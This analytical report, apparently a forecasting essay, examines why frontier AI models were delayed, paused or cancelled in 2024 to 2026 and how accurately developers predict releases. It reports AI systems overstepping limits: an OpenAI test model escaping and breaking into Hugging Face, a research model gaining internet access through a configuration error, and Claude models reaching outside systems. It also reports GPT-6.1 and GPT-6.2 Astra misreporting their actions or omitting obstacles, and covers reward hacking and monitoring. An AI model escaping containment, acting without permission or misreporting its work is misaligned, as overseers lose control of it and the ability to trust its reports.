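Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it, but never released it. The model had nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active for each token, and Meta was already using it to train the smaller Llama 4 models. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release to the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough.

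The newspaper relied on unnamed people, as in the Orion case. Poor results remain the most likely reason, because a company that announces a flagship model before it is finished presumably wants to release it. Meta could also have decided that it no longer needed Behemoth after using it to train the smaller models. The cost of running a large model is a weaker explanation here, because Meta gave its Llama models away for others to run.

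### Mythos

Since early 2026, developers have more often blamed delays on safety. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay about Anthropic's announcements, quotes the post. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission.

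A shortage of chips would also explain much of this. Some observers doubted at the time that Anthropic could serve such a large model widely. Both reasons may be true. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos to everyone anyway, it gave up less by being cautious than Amodei suggests.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The announcement followed a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI system escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also followed early evidence that Astra might reach Critical, the highest level of cyberattack capability in OpenAI's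 safety rules.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had to meet "appropriate alignment, security and monitoring standards", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. He told reporters that no single event had led to the decision, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. Models had advanced faster than researchers expected, and several observations had shown some degree of misalignment. The executives did not estimate how long the new procedures would delay OpenAI's work.

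The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

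Outside evidence supports OpenAI's account that it had a security problem. The July break-in involved another company's systems. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found several vulnerabilities when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, although they had not verified the fixes. It is harder for outsiders to check how long the pauses lasted and what they covered.

Both pauses also look like ordinary repairs. A company whose test environment leaks has to stop using it until it is fixed, whatever it thinks about the pace of AI. In August, some Astra training and evaluations already met the new security standards, but many other jobs had to wait for OpenAI to move them to safer systems. Progress then depended on how fast engineers could rebuild those systems. Altman's comments suggest that misalignment was also a reason for stopping, but they don't show how much longer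 OpenAI stopped because of it.

The new safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, which includes inference during all RL training with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If generating attempts takes 80% of an RL run's compute, monitoring increases the run's total compute by about 16%.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common industry standards. A company that has just paused has an interest in rules that would make its rivals pause too. The pause may still have put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but it lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

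### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after that release began, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from the September pause, which concerned other models.

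This is the clearest case of a model that worked but wasn't fit for release. OpenAI named the faults and the earlier model it had used for comparison. It also planned to run more RL on the same base model, so it evidently thought the problem lay in the later training. RL may have caused the problem, because if training rewards finished tasks, a model can raise its score by acting without permission or overstating what it did. This explanation is inferred from how reward hacking works, and OpenAI didn't announce it.

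OpenAI may have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra as much for quality as for safety. On CNBC, Altman treated the cancellation as a normal product decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed the model as an example of holding models back to meet safety standards. The two explanations are hard to separate for an agent that acts on a customer's files and accounts, because customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, even if it poses no wider danger. Outsiders would need the model's capability scores to judge how much OpenAI gave up by cancelling it.

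OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI hadn't completely fixed the honesty problem. According to its safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI therefore seems to have required the new model to be roughly as well aligned as the last released one, with some room for exceptions.

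### Anthropic's next base model

Anthropic twice disclosed that it had postponed its next pretraining run. In the S-1 of 26 October, it told investors that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next base model by "more than a month", as quoted by Tech Trenches. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the delay was meant to strengthen protection against theft of Anthropic's weights and intellectual property. The word "halts" in the headline is misleading, because the run had not yet started.

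Five weeks later, Amodei announced in his essay that Anthropic had moved the start "by at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had reached, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused the delay. The S-1 does describe incidents in which Claude models accessed outside systems during security tests. Anthropic responded by suspending some tests and pausing its riskier RL environments, separately from the pretraining delay.

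The two accounts agree on timing, since six weeks is more than a month. If the delay is exactly six weeks, Anthropic planned to start between 20 and 30 November and was at most ten days behind schedule when Amodei published his essay. "November to January" could also mean a delay of up to 13 weeks.

Reports of the S-1 mention only theft as the reason, while the essay adds alignment. The difference matters for the January date. Securing a computer cluster is a large job, but engineers know roughly what they have to build, whereas nobody knows how long it will take to make a model reliably aligned. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic could well do so if alignment is a firm condition.

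Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and the company alone decides when it is ready. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November is consistent with that.

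Some evidence supports Anthropic's account. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues and built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. These claims also come from Anthropic, but many employees would know if they were false. Amodei also says that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company with access like an employee's. They could in principle confirm the original date.

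Investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but MSCI also added the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the essay. The timing is still a reason for caution about Amodei's emphasis, because Anthropic had listed the delay as a risk before the share sale, and Amodei presented it as evidence of responsible leadership afterward.

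Amodei added in a footnote that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. This is plausible, since most research compute goes to experiments rather than final runs. Researchers can keep testing data and designs in December, so the run that starts in January may be better than the one planned for November. The delay would then set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, although moving so many researchers to safety projects will also slow the experiments.

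### The 14-day wait

In the same essay, Amodei announced a second restriction. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Alignment, security and other safety research is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. He wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

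The rule interrupts a feedback loop, because Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and a better Claude speeds up work on the next one. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If both counted as advancing the frontier, a 14-day wait would take up more than a quarter of the 48 days between them. But researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only two weeks of the new model's improvements. That loss is small unless the new model is much better.

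Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. That could be difficult even for a company acting in good faith, because a method that makes a model report its mistakes more honestly, for example, may also make it better at finishing long tasks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would raise the same problem and give companies a stronger incentive to stretch the definition.

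### From conditions for release to conditions for training

Early safety policies mostly restricted release. Under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would test each model for dangerous abilities and withhold it until it had suitable safeguards. Restricting release makes sense if the main danger is what customers might do with the model.

It is less suitable for current models, which can do harm before release. During RL, a model runs code and uses tools, so a poorly isolated training environment can give it access to real systems. A thief can also steal the weights as soon as they exist, and the filters on a developer's public product don't apply to a stolen copy. A developer therefore needs good isolation before RL begins, and good security before it trains a base model that others would want to steal.

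OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new ones. Models at the High level need safeguards before deployment, and models at the Critical level also need them during development, as The Decoder explains in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The requirement for safeguards during development had little practical effect until Astra approached the Critical level in August 2026.

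According to Pachocki, OpenAI then went further than its own framework and said it would revise the framework. On 29 September it published guidelines for RL training that cover alignment, isolation and monitoring. They involve safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called these "an aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI said it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It also said it wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

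These conditions are voluntary, and companies have changed earlier ones. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for early warning signs, before training a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus with third-level protections but without those detailed tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024, and that the current one defined the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

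Both companies now want conditions that apply to all developers. Amodei's proposed law would require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a frontier model, and let regulators block the training. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki proposes that developers not exceed common limits on perplexity and other measures until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Altman has backed the idea.

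A perplexity limit would make monitoring a direct constraint on scaling. Scaling laws predict loss, so a developer could estimate in advance how much compute would bring its next base model to the limit. Beyond that point, more chips wouldn't help until researchers had solved the monitoring problem. But the limit would be hard to apply fairly. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity ignores post-training, and that scores depend on a developer's data and how its models split text into tokens. A company could stay within the limit and still make a much more capable model through RL, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

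### The cases by stated cause

| Case | What the developer did | Reported or stated cause | Source of the cause | What else would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Released it as GPT-4.5, then retired it | Smaller gains than hoped | Press reports | High running costs |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Never released it | Disappointing results | Press reports | High running costs |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced it but never released it | Too little improvement | Press reports | Meta needed it only as a teacher |
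| Mythos | Held it back for about four months | Anthropic's safety mission | Anthropic | Too few chips |
| OpenAI's RL, August 2026 | Paused for two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer | Security, monitoring and alignment | OpenAI | Repairs after a break-in |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September 2026 | Paused for 11 days | Security | OpenAI | Repairs after an escape |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled the release | Dishonesty and exceeding its authority | OpenAI | A poor product |
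| Anthropic's next base model | Postponed pretraining by at least six weeks | Security, later also alignment | Anthropic | A normal gap between runs |

Journalists reported all the cases of disappointing results, while developers announced all the cases of safety delays. Companies rarely want to advertise that an expensive model turned out badly, but they can benefit from looking careful. Some of the apparent shift in reasons, from poor results in 2024 and 2025 to safety in 2026, may therefore be a change in what companies choose to announce. The July break-in and the findings by METR and Redwood make it unlikely that this explains the whole shift.

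Eight cases from three companies are too few for statistics, and some of them aren't independent. Both OpenAI pauses followed failures to contain models in the company's research systems, within three months of each other. The table also can't show how often models are delayed, held back or shelved, because nobody knows how many models developers released on time or how many they quietly dropped.

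Outsiders noticed the missing Claude 3.5 Opus only because Anthropic had publicly promised it. They learned of the pretraining delay because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had to describe its risks. A private company that announces no dates can be months late with a model, or cancel one it never named publicly, without outsiders knowing.

No developer in the table blames a lack of chips, although a shortage may have contributed to the Mythos delay, and high running costs may have caused the largest models of 2024 to fail. Compute shortages may also hold models back in ways the table doesn't show, because a developer with too few chips can plan a smaller model from the start and have no delay to announce.

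## What developers say is missing and when they expect the next model

Developers sometimes talk publicly about their next model, usually in terms vague enough that a delay wouldn't contradict them. Outsiders can learn more from a statement if some event could prove it wrong.

### Dates, ranges and refusals

Release dates are the easiest developer claims to check. In August 2025, Elon Musk said his AI company would release Grok 5 before the end of the year. In November he moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. Grok 5 was not released by either deadline. He could have met either one by giving the name to whatever model was ready, and any developer can do the same with a numbered model.

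Developers more often give vague ranges. In February 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that GPT-4.5 was "weeks" away and GPT-5 "months". GPT-4.5 came out 15 days later. The GPT-5 estimate is harder to check. Most people would say "a year" at about twelve months, so "months" could mean anything from two to eleven.

Some statements depend on a condition. In his essay *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), Altman suggested that with 10 gigawatts of computing, AI might work out how to cure cancer. OpenAI ended that year with 1.9 gigawatts. Nobody can test the claim until somebody devotes 10 gigawatts to the problem, and even then failure wouldn't disprove it, because Altman only said "maybe". Amodei plans to start pretraining in January if Anthropic is satisfied with its safety work, but only Anthropic knows whether it is satisfied. A condition is more useful when outsiders can observe it. Anthropic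 says on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it will sell its shares "as soon as practicable" after the registration takes effect. The regulator announces when that happens, so outsiders could have seen a long delay afterwards.

Internal goals differ from forecasts because a company may set a goal that it expects to miss half the time. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that it "may totally fail". Whether OpenAI met the first deadline depends on what counts as an intern, which OpenAI defined itself. By October 2026, its agents were finishing 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and managers would disagree about whether that is good enough for an intern.

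Developers also don't always give a date. Altman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in December 2025 that he didn't know when OpenAI would call a model GPT-6, a name the company can assign as it chooses. That gave no date to check, but he also said he expected significantly better models in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 that March, so his prediction was correct if GPT-5.4 counts as significantly better.

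Anthropic told investors in its revised prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This is legal risk language, not a prediction about the next run.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-5

Altman spoke about GPT-5 many times before OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. The table shows how far off it was each time.

| Date | What Altman said | Time until release |
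|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI was working on it, with no release date | 21 months |
| October 2024 | OpenAI would release nothing called GPT-5 that year | 9 months |
| February 2025 | It was "months" away | just under 6 months |
| April 2025 | It would come in a few months | 4 months |
| June 2025 | "Probably sometime this summer" | about 7 weeks |

None of these statements was false, but the early ones gave little information about the date. The October 2024 statement ruled out only the last two months of the year. Altman's reasons were more informative. He said on Reddit that the models had become too complex for OpenAI to release as many things in parallel as it wanted, and that it faced hard decisions about how to allocate its compute. This fits later estimates that OpenAI used far more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

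About 33 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Assuming the same gap before GPT-5 would have put its release in late December 2025, nearly five months too late. If "months" meant two to eleven, Altman's February statement gave a range from April 2025 to January 2026. That range included both the actual release date and the December estimate, so the statement barely improved on that estimate. The June statement was much better, because it gave a window of about three months and OpenAI released the model within it.

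Altman was less accurate about what OpenAI would release. In February he said that GPT-5 would include the reasoning model o3, which OpenAI would no longer release separately. He reversed this in April, and o3 came out that month. He explained that combining everything was harder than OpenAI had expected, that GPT-5 would be better than originally planned, and that OpenAI wanted enough capacity to meet demand. Even as head of the company, he had misjudged the integration work, though his timing estimate was loose enough to still hold.

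The name GPT-5 also changed meaning during development. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Orion was OpenAI's GPT-5 project, that it had been running for over 18 months, and that Microsoft had expected to see the model around the middle of 2024. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 and used the name GPT-5 for a system built around newer reasoning methods. People who heard in 2023 that GPT-5 was in development were therefore probably hearing about a different model from the one later released under that name. If the Journal was right, the original project was more than six months late by Microsoft's expectations, though none of Altman's public statements mentions a missed date.

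### The shorter gap to GPT-6

Less than two weeks after the GPT-5 launch, Altman told reporters that GPT-6 would take less time than GPT-5 had. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about 13 months after GPT-5, so the gap was less than half as long.

The claim was easy to get right, though, because OpenAI could have waited until the end of 2027 to release GPT-6 and still met it. GPT-2 came 8 months after the first GPT and GPT-3 came 15 months after that, so two of the three earlier gaps were also shorter than 29 months. A reader who took the claim as a sign that GPT-6 was only a few months away would have been wrong.

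OpenAI also decides what to call its models. If it had chosen a name like GPT-5.7, which it reportedly considered, Altman's prediction would have remained unresolved even with the same model released on the same day. The record therefore shows that OpenAI released a major model about a year after GPT-5, but it shows very little about how well Altman can forecast.

Altman also told the reporters that people want memory, meaning a model that gets to know its user. A model can do this with saved notes, without the kind of learning that many researchers think is missing.

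### Who thinks what is missing

| Person | When | What is missing | Would more scale supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February and November 2026 | Good enough alignment and security for the next generation | He expects scale to supply most of the ability |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | November 2026 | Reliable monitoring of what models do | More ability, yes, but not the monitoring |
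| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August and December 2025 | Continual learning | Unclear |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January and February 2026 | Continual learning, long-term planning and consistency | Possibly, but he expects to need one or two breakthroughs |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | Generalising as well as people do | No |
| Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI co-founder | October 2025 | Continual learning, better computer use and more | No, it needs about a decade of work |
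| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | November 2025 | A model of how the physical world behaves | No |

Amodei made the fullest case for scaling in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He gave a 90% chance that AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and about an even chance that it would do so within one to three. He said continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad pretraining and RL could cover most of what people learn on the job, and a very long context could cover much of the rest. He also thought developers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. His main doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

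By November, Amodei was giving alignment and security as the reasons Anthropic couldn't start its next pretraining run. Pachocki proposed common limits on perplexity, which would cap how well a base model predicts text. Such a cap would make sense only if he expected better prediction to keep making models more capable. Both therefore expect to know how to make a stronger model before they know how to supervise it.

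Altman's position is less clear. In January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most human work) "as we have traditionally understood it". At the GPT-5 launch in August, he said the model lacked something important because it didn't keep learning from what it came across in use. In December, he compared the missing ability to that of a toddler, who can find out one day that they can't do something and get better at it by the next. These statements are compatible only if the traditional understanding of AGI doesn't include learning after training, or if OpenAI thought it already knew how to add it, and Altman hasn't said which is the case.

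Hassabis is between the two camps. At Davos in January 2026, he kept to his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He argued that coding and maths had advanced quickly because a program can check the answers, whereas checking an answer in science often requires an experiment, and that coming up with a good question is harder still. The following month in New Delhi, he complained that models could win gold medals at the mathematics olympiad and still get simple sums wrong. He has said that Google DeepMind puts about half its effort into scaling and half into new ideas, which suggests that the company isn't sure about either.

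Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024, told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research. He thinks models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first, only more so. He estimated that a system that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away. He later clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

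Karpathy thinks agents have several separate problems that no single idea will solve. He told Patel that they lacked continual learning and couldn't use computers well enough, among other gaps, and that working through them all would take about a decade. He also criticised RL for learning so little from each long attempt, which is close to Ord's point about bits of information. In February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since. One of the gaps had shrunk within four months, which he hadn't predicted, though his ten-year forecast could still be right.

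LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system has to learn how the world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. One of his older arguments was that errors compound as a model writes one token at a time, which should make long answers almost always fail. That argument holds only if models can't repair their mistakes, and the growth in the length of tasks they can complete suggests that they can. Those are software tasks, though, and they barely test whether models can plan in the physical world.

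These people disagree less about the next model than the table suggests. Even Sutskever expects scaling to keep producing better models, and nobody in the table thinks the successor to Fable 5.2 needs a breakthrough to beat it on most tests. They mainly disagree about whether a series of such models will ever learn a new job the way a person does. Their views on missing ideas therefore matter for predicting when AGI will arrive, but have little bearing on when the next model will be released.

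### Sholto Douglas on continual learning

Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The podcast No Priors broadcast his prediction in December 2025 as part of a collection of forecasts for the coming year. He also predicted that other office workers would go through what programmers had just experienced, that companies would begin testing robots in homes, and that software engineering would change dramatically.

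With less than a month of 2026 left, nobody has shown publicly that the prediction about continual learning came true. In the published tests, even the best system learned only modestly from experience, and the leading models still come with frozen weights.

Douglas can defend the prediction in two ways. "Satisfying" has no agreed meaning, and someone who uses an agent with good notes every day may already be satisfied. Anthropic could also have a working method that it hasn't released, perhaps because of the safety problems with a model that keeps changing. But if an unannounced internal success counted, no outsider could show that the prediction was wrong, and by the ordinary meaning of his words it is on course to fail.

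He was presumably speaking from knowledge of Anthropic's research. His apparent miss illustrates that inside knowledge is less useful for predicting when a research problem will be solved than for predicting when a model will be released. A team can see that its experiments are going well without knowing how many obstacles remain.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's leaders give more specific timelines in interviews than in the company's prospectus. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In its October 2026 S-1, Anthropic describes similar dangers but gives almost no dates, warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

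The two statements are consistent. American investors can sue over promises that turn out badly, and a law that protects companies from many lawsuits over their forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to list as many risks as possible and avoid making promises. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. The length is evidence of caution, and possibly of how unusual the business is, but it doesn't show how likely each risk is.

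Anthropic's warnings about training are vague. It says that a run may take weeks or months and cost "many millions of dollars". At the prices used earlier, a frontier run could cost between half a billion and a billion dollars, but the phrase would also cover a $20 million run. Anthropic also warns that it may be unable to train competitive models if it can't get enough compute or allocates it badly, which is a risk for any developer in any year.

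Statements about what has already happened are much more useful. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, a US appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as merely possible when it has already occurred. This gives companies a reason to admit problems they have already had. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed its next pretraining run by more than a month. Mills reports that it also acknowledged underestimating its compute needs in the past. Frontier developers rarely admit forecasting errors, and this one was in the cautious direction. Anthropic adds that if it overestimates demand next time, it will be left paying for expensive infrastructure that it hardly uses.

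Anthropic says in its IPO filing that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities during training, which the company may not discover until after release (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Altman made a similar point about GPT-5 in November 2023, telling the Financial Times that until OpenAI had trained the model, predicting exactly what it would do that GPT-4 couldn't was a guessing game. A developer can therefore be unsure what a model will be able to do even when it knows fairly well when the model will be ready.

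Anthropic expects its models to speed up AI development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that Claude helps to build better versions of Claude. He reads Anthropic as saying that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

The plan also makes it harder for Anthropic to judge its own progress. Models write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company as saying that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". If Anthropic delays its next pretraining run until alignment improves, such a decline would make the start date harder to predict,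 even for Anthropic.

### What developers know and what they want

Developers have information that would be very useful for a forecast. They can compare the loss during a training run with the predicted curve, and they use the next model before its name is public. They also know when their chips will arrive and how many researchers are working on each problem. Altman's statements about GPT-5 became more precise as the release approached, as one would expect from someone who could see the schedule.

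Developers can't always predict releases, even in the short term. OpenAI had finished GPT-6.1 Astra but cancelled it after safety tests. Nobody can predict the result of a safety test from a construction schedule or a loss curve.

Developers also have reasons, most obviously fundraising, to say things that aren't their best guess. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Days later, it published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other developers agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. The timing doesn't prove anything about Anthropic's motives, since Amodei had held similar views for years before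 the company had shares to sell. But a warning that AI will soon be enormously powerful also promotes the product, whether or not the speaker believes it.

Developers that rely on new models for revenue have another reason to promise a lot, because they want customers to believe that a better model is always coming. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier.

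AI companies have little reason to worry that announcing the next model early will hurt sales of the current one, as it does in many industries where buyers decide to wait. Anthropic earned 83% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from usage rather than subscriptions, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Customers who pay by the token gain little by waiting, since they can use today's model and switch on the day the new one arrives.

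Hiring pushes in the same direction, because good researchers can choose where they work and many want to be at the company that gets there first. Sutskever and LeCun, by contrast, each founded a company on the idea that scaling current methods is not enough, so they need investors and recruits to believe it. If a reader discounts Amodei's view because of his financial interest, the same reasoning applies to theirs.

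Regulation gives developers mixed motives when they predict fast progress. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, Amodei calls himself "one of the most bullish" people about how quickly AI will improve, and says he became more outspoken as powerful systems got closer. That same year, he argued against a ten-year ban on state AI laws and for limits on chip exports to China. Short timelines make both arguments more urgent, but they also make rules that would bind Anthropic more likely. The company had told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them, so someone who only wanted to protect the business might well have said less.

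Anthropic's computing orders may be a better guide to what it expects than Amodei's interviews are, because ordering too much could bankrupt the company. The Irish Times observes that start-ups often make bold claims about huge opportunities but don't usually back them as heavily as Anthropic, which has promised to pay for close to $1 trillion of computing. Amodei said in his February interview that if he bought $1 trillion of computing for a given year and revenue came in at $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He would therefore buy less than his most optimistic forecast implied.

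But the orders are a bet on demand for AI over many years, and they would make sense whether the next model arrived in March or in September. Anthropic also decided on them while demand was changing very fast. The former analyst Henry Blodget calculated that its revenue grew 88% during February 2026 and only 4% during September. In the revised prospectus, the company says it doesn't expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. Investors can infer that Anthropic is serious about its long-term forecast, but they can learn almost nothing from the orders about when it will release its next base model.

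### How good their records are

There seems to be no systematic study of how accurately frontier developers predict their own models. The closest work, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third of the predictors put it 15 to 25 years in the future, whatever year they were writing in, and experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. These findings are a good reason to distrust anyone's date for AGI, but they provide little evidence about whether a chief executive knows what the company will release next quarter.

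The statements in this table are at least possible to score.

| Statement | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2025: GPT-4.5 in "weeks" | under two months | Right, after 15 days |
| Altman, April 2025: o3 in a couple of weeks | about two weeks | Right, after 12 days |
| Altman, June 2025: GPT-5 probably in the summer | about three months | Right, after 7 weeks |
| Altman, August 2025: a shorter gap to GPT-6 | 29 months | Right, after 13 months |
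| Anthropic, June 2024: Claude 3.5 Opus later in the year | about six months | Wrong, never released |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code | three to six months | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
| Musk, August 2025: Grok 5 by the end of the year | under five months | Wrong |
| Musk, November 2025: Grok 5 in the first quarter | under five months | Wrong |
| Douglas, December 2025: continual learning solved in 2026 | about a year | Not met in public so far |

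Whether Amodei's prediction about code came true depends on whose code he meant. In March 2025 he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and possibly all of it in twelve. He later said that the 90% figure had come true for many teams inside Anthropic. In September 2026, a year after the six months ended, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. AI probably writes a larger share of the code at Anthropic than at most companies, so the average software company was almost certainly well below 90% in September 2025. Even so, it would have been more accurate to treat the prediction as about a year too early than to dismiss it as absurd.

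Every statement in the table with a deadline of three months or less came true. Those that allowed about four to six months all failed, and the only long-range success was the easy claim about GPT-6. This pattern is consistent with developers being able to foresee a release a few months ahead and mostly guessing beyond that.

The sample is too small and selective to prove that the length of a deadline affects whether a prediction comes true. It consists of well-known statements, and people remember predictions that came true neatly or failed badly. Altman also made all the successful predictions and none of the failed ones. He may be more careful than Musk about what he promises, in which case the length of the deadline matters little.

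## How forecasters use compute estimates and developers' statements

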